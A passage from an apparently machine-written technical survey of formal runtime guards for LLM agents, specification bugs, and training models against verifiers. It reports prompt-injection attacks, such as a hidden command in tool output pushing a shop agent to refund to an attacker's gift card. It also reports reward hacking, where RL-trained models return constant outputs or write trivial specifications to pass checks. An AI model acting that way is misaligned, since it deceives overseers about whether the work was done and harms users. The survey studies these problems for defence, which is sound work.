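| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

On average, agents based on open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's design guarantees perfect scores as long as the rules are right and the tools report their state correctly, so the increase in completed tasks is more informative. It shows that the agents often found a permitted way to finish.

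The rules may be wrong, however. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The formal rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but on its own it would accept a stranger's gift card. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) opens with a very similar attack, in which a command hidden in a tool's output makes a shop's agent try to use an attacker's gift card. The paper's system refuses because the card isn't on the customer's account.

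LeanGuard uses the same specification for proof and monitoring. Its policies are Lean programs that the monitor runs directly and that researchers can prove theorems about. Its rules can require, for example, that an event has happened before or that a condition has held ever since. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, the monitor's decision agrees with a separately defined temporal meaning of the rules. LeanGuard refuses a call if it can't evaluate a relevant rule. For example, if a rule forbids refunds on disputed orders and the list of disputes fails to load, LeanGuard refuses the refund, whereas a careless program might treat the order as undisputed and permit it.

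In tests with five small and medium-sized Qwen models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, while agents with LeanGuard made none. The 33 calls came from 28 of about 1,390 conversations, so violations were rare on this benchmark. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused a call. When it also named the violated rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded result.

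On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had permission only to read data, so their success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes to data. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

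Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the refused one. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent tries to spend 70, the search can propose 40 and prove that the policy permits it. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on 252 recorded refusals caused by argument values, and it found a permitted alternative for 88. In 64 of these, the alternative sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these proposals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the proposals would have helped.

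### Checking answers instead of actions

A check on tool calls can't stop an agent from giving harmful advice. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

AWS sells a service that checks the answers themselves, called Automated Reasoning checks. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, except for final-sale items. The formal rule is

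return_allowed ↔ days ≤ 30 ∧ ¬final_sale

A customer writes that she bought a lamp 20 days ago, not in a final sale, and the agent replies that she can return it. Language models translate this exchange into days = 20, final_sale = false and the claim return_allowed = true. A solver then checks the claim against the rule. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists the possible verdicts, which include:

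- "valid", as in this example
- "invalid", for instance if she bought the lamp 40 days ago
- "satisfiable", if the claim could be true but doesn't follow, for instance because she didn't mention whether it was a final sale
- "impossible", if the premises contradict each other

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. The solver's work is mathematically rigorous, but the translation before it is not. If the customer wrote that the lamp arrived 20 days ago, and the translation recorded this as the date of purchase, the solver would reason correctly from a wrong fact.

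According to *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, AWS's service reports that a text is ambiguous instead of giving a verdict if confidence in the translation falls below a threshold. AWS also recommends testing the rules and the translation separately. The rules usually start as prose too, and according to *VERAFI* (2025), the method behind the service gives each formal rule a readable English version. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes another safeguard, translating a requirement several times and treating disagreement between the translations as a sign of ambiguity.

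### What the checks take on trust

Translation also affects some checks on actions. VeriGuard's verified function needs arguments such as the recipient of an email, and a language model extracts these from the agent's text. If the model overlooks a recipient, the function correctly approves an incomplete list. LeanGuard avoids this problem for most facts by reading them from the shop's database, but a customer's agreement to a change may appear only in the conversation. In the τ²-bench experiments, a separate call to a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and a later audit found some incorrect confirmations. The proof covers how LeanGuard uses a confirmation, but not whether the customer gave it.

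A contract can't specify a definite effect for some tools. For example, a tool that runs any command on a computer takes a single string, which could list a folder or delete it. LeanGuard refuses calls to such tools, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped on DTap. Refusing them is reasonable for a shop's agent, but a coding agent would lose one of its main tools. AgentSpec instead searches the program for risky patterns, such as a request to an unapproved website followed by a command that prints the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would make the search more accurate.

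A series of permitted calls can still cause harm. An agent may be allowed to read a customer's address and to send email, but doing both can leak the address. A rule about sequences of calls can forbid this combination only if somebody has thought of it. The rule must also track the right history. For example, an attacker can evade a limit on refunds per conversation by starting a new conversation after every refund.

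## How far can the specification be trusted as the judge?

A monitor can perfectly enforce a formula that limits refunds per conversation even when the formula is weaker than the rule the shop intended. Proofs have the same limitation, because they show that a program meets its specification, not that the specification matches what anyone intended.

### Proved and still wrong

The simplest mistake in a specification is to require less than its writer meant. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a sorting contract that requires only that the output be as long as the input. A routine that sorts in descending order satisfies it. A contract can also leave out a case, such as a null argument. Or its precondition can be vacuous, so that no input satisfies it. If the precondition requires both n > 0 and n < 0, a verifier will prove any postcondition.

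A postcondition can also be too strong. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, gives the example of a sorting contract that requires the output to be both sorted and equal to the input. No routine can satisfy this for an unsorted list, so the proof fails and somebody investigates. Weak postconditions and vacuous preconditions give no such warning, because they make the proof easier.

These mistakes occur in real systems. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that attackers could spend the same money twice in a verified smart contract that was already in use. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed this.

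### IronSpec

Goldweber and colleagues built IronSpec to test specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It combines three techniques.

A sanity checker compares each contract with the method's inputs and outputs without running the verifier. It raises a high-severity flag if no postcondition depends on the input or if none constrains the output. The flag is medium-severity if the postconditions constrain only part of the output, and low-severity if they depend on only part of the input. For example, a sorting contract that requires only ascending order gets a high-severity flag because its postcondition doesn't depend on the input.

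In the second technique, a tester writes small proofs about particular values. For example, the tester claims that the sorting contract rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. The verifier can't prove this, but the contract may be wrong or the verifier may just need help. The tester then tries the opposite claim, that the contract accepts this output. That proof succeeds, so the contract is too weak. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these proofs for five small specifications and found every planted error. Only 21 of the proofs needed extra help, an average of 1.7 lines each.

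The third technique is mutation. Ordinary mutation testing makes small changes to a program and checks whether the tests notice. IronSpec changes the specification instead:

1. It makes one small change, such as replacing ≤ with <.
2. It discards the new version if it is equivalent to the original or weaker, since the old proof would cover it anyway.
3. It discards versions that make the specification vacuous.
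4. It runs the full proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it reports the new version to the tester.

Such a report means that the program satisfies a stricter specification than the one its developers wrote. The original therefore permits behaviour that the program never shows, and the tester has to decide whether this was intended. For example, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies the sorting contract with < as well as with ≤. A correct sorting routine fails the version with < because it can return [1, 1]. (For preconditions, IronSpec looks for weaker versions instead of stronger ones.)

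Goldweber and colleagues applied IronSpec to six open-source verified systems and found ten specification bugs, with at least one in each system. The systems' developers confirmed all ten.

| System | Bugs | Source of the first hint | Example of what the specification got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | Sanity checker | A constructor could ignore its input |
| Eth2.0, part of Ethereum | 1 | Sanity checker | Parts of a result could have any value |
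| AWS Encryption SDK library | 2 | Sanity checker | Encryption could return a single zero byte for any message |
| QBFT, a consensus protocol | 3 | Proofs about particular values | The model of an attacker was too restricted |
| Distributed Validator protocol | 1 | Mutation | The model did not properly define which attestations an attacker could create |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Mutation | A server that always returned an error would pass |

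The three bugs in QBFT partly cancelled one another out. The specification prevented attackers from forwarding some signed data that real attackers could forward, but it let them use honest servers' signatures they had not received. When the researchers removed the restriction on forwarding, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a sequence of steps that violated safety.

These results are strong evidence that experts overlook specification bugs, although six systems are too few to estimate how common such bugs are. The results also don't show that the systems were failing in use. For the five bugs that the sanity checker hinted at, the existing code appeared correct, but a faulty later version could pass the same proof. The developers of daisy-nfsd already knew about their bug.

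The mutation method reported 61 altered specifications as hints across all the experiments, and 13 of these hints were false. The method can miss an error that the program and the specification share. A person also has to interpret every hint, which took one to two hours for the file server and up to several days for the larger protocols.

### Proving tests instead of running them

Known examples can test a specification more systematically. In *Testing Library Specifications by Verifying Conformance Tests*, Kiniry, Zimmerman and Hyland take tests that a Java library already passes and try to prove, from the library's contracts alone, that the tests must pass.

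Suppose a test sorts [3, 1, 2] and asserts that the result is [1, 2, 3]. Running the test checks the sorting routine, but a verifier analysing it uses only the routine's contract. If the contract requires only that the result be ordered, the verifier can't rule out [1, 1, 2], so the proof fails. Kiniry and colleagues do this by giving the test framework its own contracts. "Assert P" has the precondition P, and "fail" has the precondition "false", so a successful proof means that no assertion can fail and the program never reaches "fail".

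One example is getChars, a Java method that copies characters from a string into an array. Java's official tests check that passing null instead of an array causes a particular exception. Some versions of the JML tools, including one from 2009, came with a contract that omitted this case. Trying to formally verify the test against that contract would have revealed the omission.

Kiniry and colleagues measure a contract's usefulness by the percentage of tests that a verifier can prove from it. All 29 classes in their case studies reached 100%, but this is weak evidence for the method, because they kept revising each contract until it did. They also insist that somebody write the tests without reference to the contract. Tests whose oracles come from the contract, as jmlunit's do, pass exactly when the contract holds, even if the contract is trivial.

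Known-bad examples can also expose mistakes in a specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes contracts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for 110 Dafny programs. The verifier accepted four incorrect contracts, three with a precondition that was too weak and one with a postcondition that was too strong. The researchers added statements that the verifier should reject and told the model whenever the verifier accepted one. The model then corrected all four contracts.

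### Contracts written by language models

Researchers usually call a machine-written contract sound, or correct, if correct behaviour never violates it, and complete if it rejects faulty behaviour. (Barr and colleagues swap the two terms for test oracles.) Some studies check both properties by running tests, while *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) uses a verifier, which must prove the original program against the contract and reject every faulty version.

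*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) contains 420 methods from 121 Python and Java projects, with about 24 faulty versions of each. A postcondition counts as complete if the original method satisfies it in every test and each faulty version violates it. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding standard. A contract must pass the verifier, accept at least 75% of the valid results tried and reject at least 75% of the altered ones.

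| Benchmark | Model or agent | Correct or verified | Also meets the standard for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostcondBench | GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| PostcondBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| SpecGenBench | Codex with gpt-6.1-sol | 88% | 60% |
| SpecGenBench | The same, with feedback from Spec-Harness | 88% | 75% |
| FormalBench-120 | Codex with gpt-6.1-sol | 74% | 25% |
| FormalBench-120 | The same, with feedback from Spec-Harness | 69% | 41% |

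The gap between the last two columns is large on every benchmark. When Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect postconditions, 54% misused the contract language, often by applying "old" to a variable that didn't exist before the call. Another 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. In 78% of 50 cases where a correct postcondition missed a faulty version, the reason was that it constrained the return value too weakly. Giving Claude a short guide to the contract language raised its share of correct answers to 81.4%, but its share of complete ones to only 28.3%.

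Misu and colleagues illustrate both kinds of mistake with a method that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. The machine-written contract requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it allows "a" to become "Q". Its precondition also excludes "+", even though the method handles it correctly. The verifier accepted this contract.

Verification rates can therefore be misleading. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 verified contracts from language models and older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and 5.6% came with code the model had changed. Only 35.6% met the 75% standard. Houdini is an older tool that generates clauses from templates and deletes those the verifier refutes. It had the highest verification rate on SpecGenBench, 94.2%, but only 2% of its contracts there met the standard. The verifier never refutes a precondition,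 so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. In about nine out of ten of Houdini's verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

Spec-Harness's verdict matched that of two human reviewers for only 67 of 100 contracts. Its separate scores for preconditions and postconditions still helped coding agents, and the gains in the table were measured on tests the agents never saw.

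Models can also start from existing specifications. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning*, propose turning programs, contracts and proofs into graphs whose nodes stand for things like variables and conditions. A language model would add information about each node's meaning, and a matching algorithm would look for a similar program whose contract or proof engineers could adapt. They have built the graphs for C, Java and Dafny programs, but the adaptation is still a plan. A verifier would have to check any adapted proof, but it wouldn't detect that the original contract was too weak, so reuse could spread the same mistake to many programs.

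### Turning a formula into a loss

Training can make a weak specification much more harmful, because training searches for whatever behaviour scores well. One way to train a network against a specification is to turn the formula into a loss, a number that training is designed to reduce.

For the car in front of the wall, the controller must choose a velocity v with p + Tv > 0. A differentiable logic replaces this yes/no condition with a number that changes gradually with v. With a margin of 0.1 m, one possible translation is

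loss = max(0, 0.1 − (p + Tv))

At p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s, the loss is 2.6 for a velocity of −25 m/s and 0 for −18 m/s. Raising v from −25 to −24 reduces the loss by 0.5, so training pushes the network towards higher velocities. The loss includes a margin because otherwise it would be 0 at −20 m/s, which violates the condition. The precondition p > 0 determines which positions the training program samples.

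The formula still permits a car that never moves. Suppose the engineers rule this out by requiring v to be at most −1 m/s whenever p > 2. This gives a second loss term, max(0, v + 1), at those positions. If "and" is translated as addition, the total loss at 10 m is 1 for v = 0, 0 for v = −18 and 2.6 for v = −25.

The translation also changes what "and" means. In logic, both conditions must hold, but with a sum, training can violate one condition slightly if that improves the other more. Chiatti and colleagues describe fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth, as a common way to make formulas differentiable. They also describe an alternative, a "shield layer" that avoids such compromises by assigning zero probability to outputs that violate a constraint.

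### Turning a verdict into a reward

When a language model writes a program and its proof, the verifier's result can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts, the verifier scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given contracts. Its average reward on separate validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 means a verified program. But Tan looked at examples and found that some of the success was "specification hacking". In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program always returned 0. In another task, the contract included a function that calculated the right answer,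 and the model's program just called it.

The first program is wrong, but the second gives the correct result and is a problem mainly because the model learns little from the task. Tan examined only five tasks at each stage, so the thesis doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from either kind of shortcut.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications were not unfaithful, revealing or trivial. On these tasks, the reward rose from 0.003 to only 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better, solving 31.1% of validation tasks after training, up from 5.4% before. So training against a verifier can improve performance on carefully selected specifications, though by much less than the first experiment suggested.

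The incentive is even worse when the model also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model trained in this way exploited the reward by writing weak specifications that were trivial to verify. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that this happens because an empty specification passes the verifier, while a serious attempt often fails and so gets less reward. It therefore gives no reward for postconditions such as "true", preconditions such as "false", added assumptions or changes to the program. This stops the crudest shortcuts, but a postcondition such as "the result is not negative" can still be far too weak, so SpecRL also rewards completeness, which it measures with tests.

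In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the specification fixed and check that the model returns it unchanged. They also give credit for partial proofs, since a yes/no reward provides no guidance when every attempt fails.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
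| Specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or lower |

With this reward, a model with 35 billion parameters improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on unseen programming tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. It also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on programs in Rust, a language absent from the training. With an otherwise identical yes/no reward, the model reached 71.0% on the DafnyBench tasks.

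This is good evidence that the model learned to write programs and proofs that satisfy given specifications. It can't show that the specifications were adequate, because the check for alterations protects a weak specification as well as a strong one. Tan's filter kept only 294 of the 443 DafnyBench tasks it considered, although it removed some of the others for being too easy.

Ma and colleagues also used a different judge, the projects' own tests, to assess an agent's repairs to real Python projects. For each fault, the agent had to repair the code and write a verified program that modelled the required behaviour, without ever seeing the tests. The share of successful repairs on unseen faults rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, while the share of verified models rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. Without a second model that helped with proofs, the share of successful repairs showed no clear upward trend.

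The increase in successful repairs is encouraging, but it can't all be attributed to the specification, because the reward in this experiment also included passing hidden tests for the training faults. In the final results, a verified model often came with a failed repair. The proof was about the model of the behaviour, and nothing proved that the repair to the project matched it.

### Should developers hold back a second specification?

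If a learner's score on its training specification rises, its behaviour may have improved, or it may have found a gap in the specification. The score alone doesn't show which happened, but a second specification that never influences training can, as long as it doesn't have the same gap. For example, a few correct answers to Cowbell Packing would have exposed the program that always returned 0. For the same reason, Kiniry and colleagues want independent tests, and Misu and colleagues score agents on tests the agents haven't seen.

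A complete specification, such as the one for sorting, leaves nothing to exploit, because any routine that provably returns an ordered permutation of its input does sort. But developers rarely know that a specification is complete, even when the system has a proof, as all six in the IronSpec study did. For a learned controller or a language-model agent, the specification usually covers only part of what people want.

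If training on a safety requirement would make a system safer, developers can train on it and hold back a different way of checking it. For instance, they could train a car using p + Tv > 0 at sampled positions, then evaluate it on complete drives with a delayed controller. The car still learns to avoid the wall, and the evaluation can reveal whether it learned only to satisfy the formula.

Finding an independent second specification is harder. Two specifications derived from the same English sentence may share a misreading, just as VeriGuard's function and contract may. Tests written by a project's own developers, like those used to judge the repairs, are more independent, but most new systems don't have any.

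Even an independent specification gradually becomes less useful as a judge if developers keep using it to choose between versions of a model, just as a fixed set of test images does. Ma and colleagues report the best result from any version on their held-out tasks, so their final figures are probably somewhat too high. Using new tasks for the last evaluation would avoid this, but someone would have to write them each time, and writing good specifications was already the laborious part.
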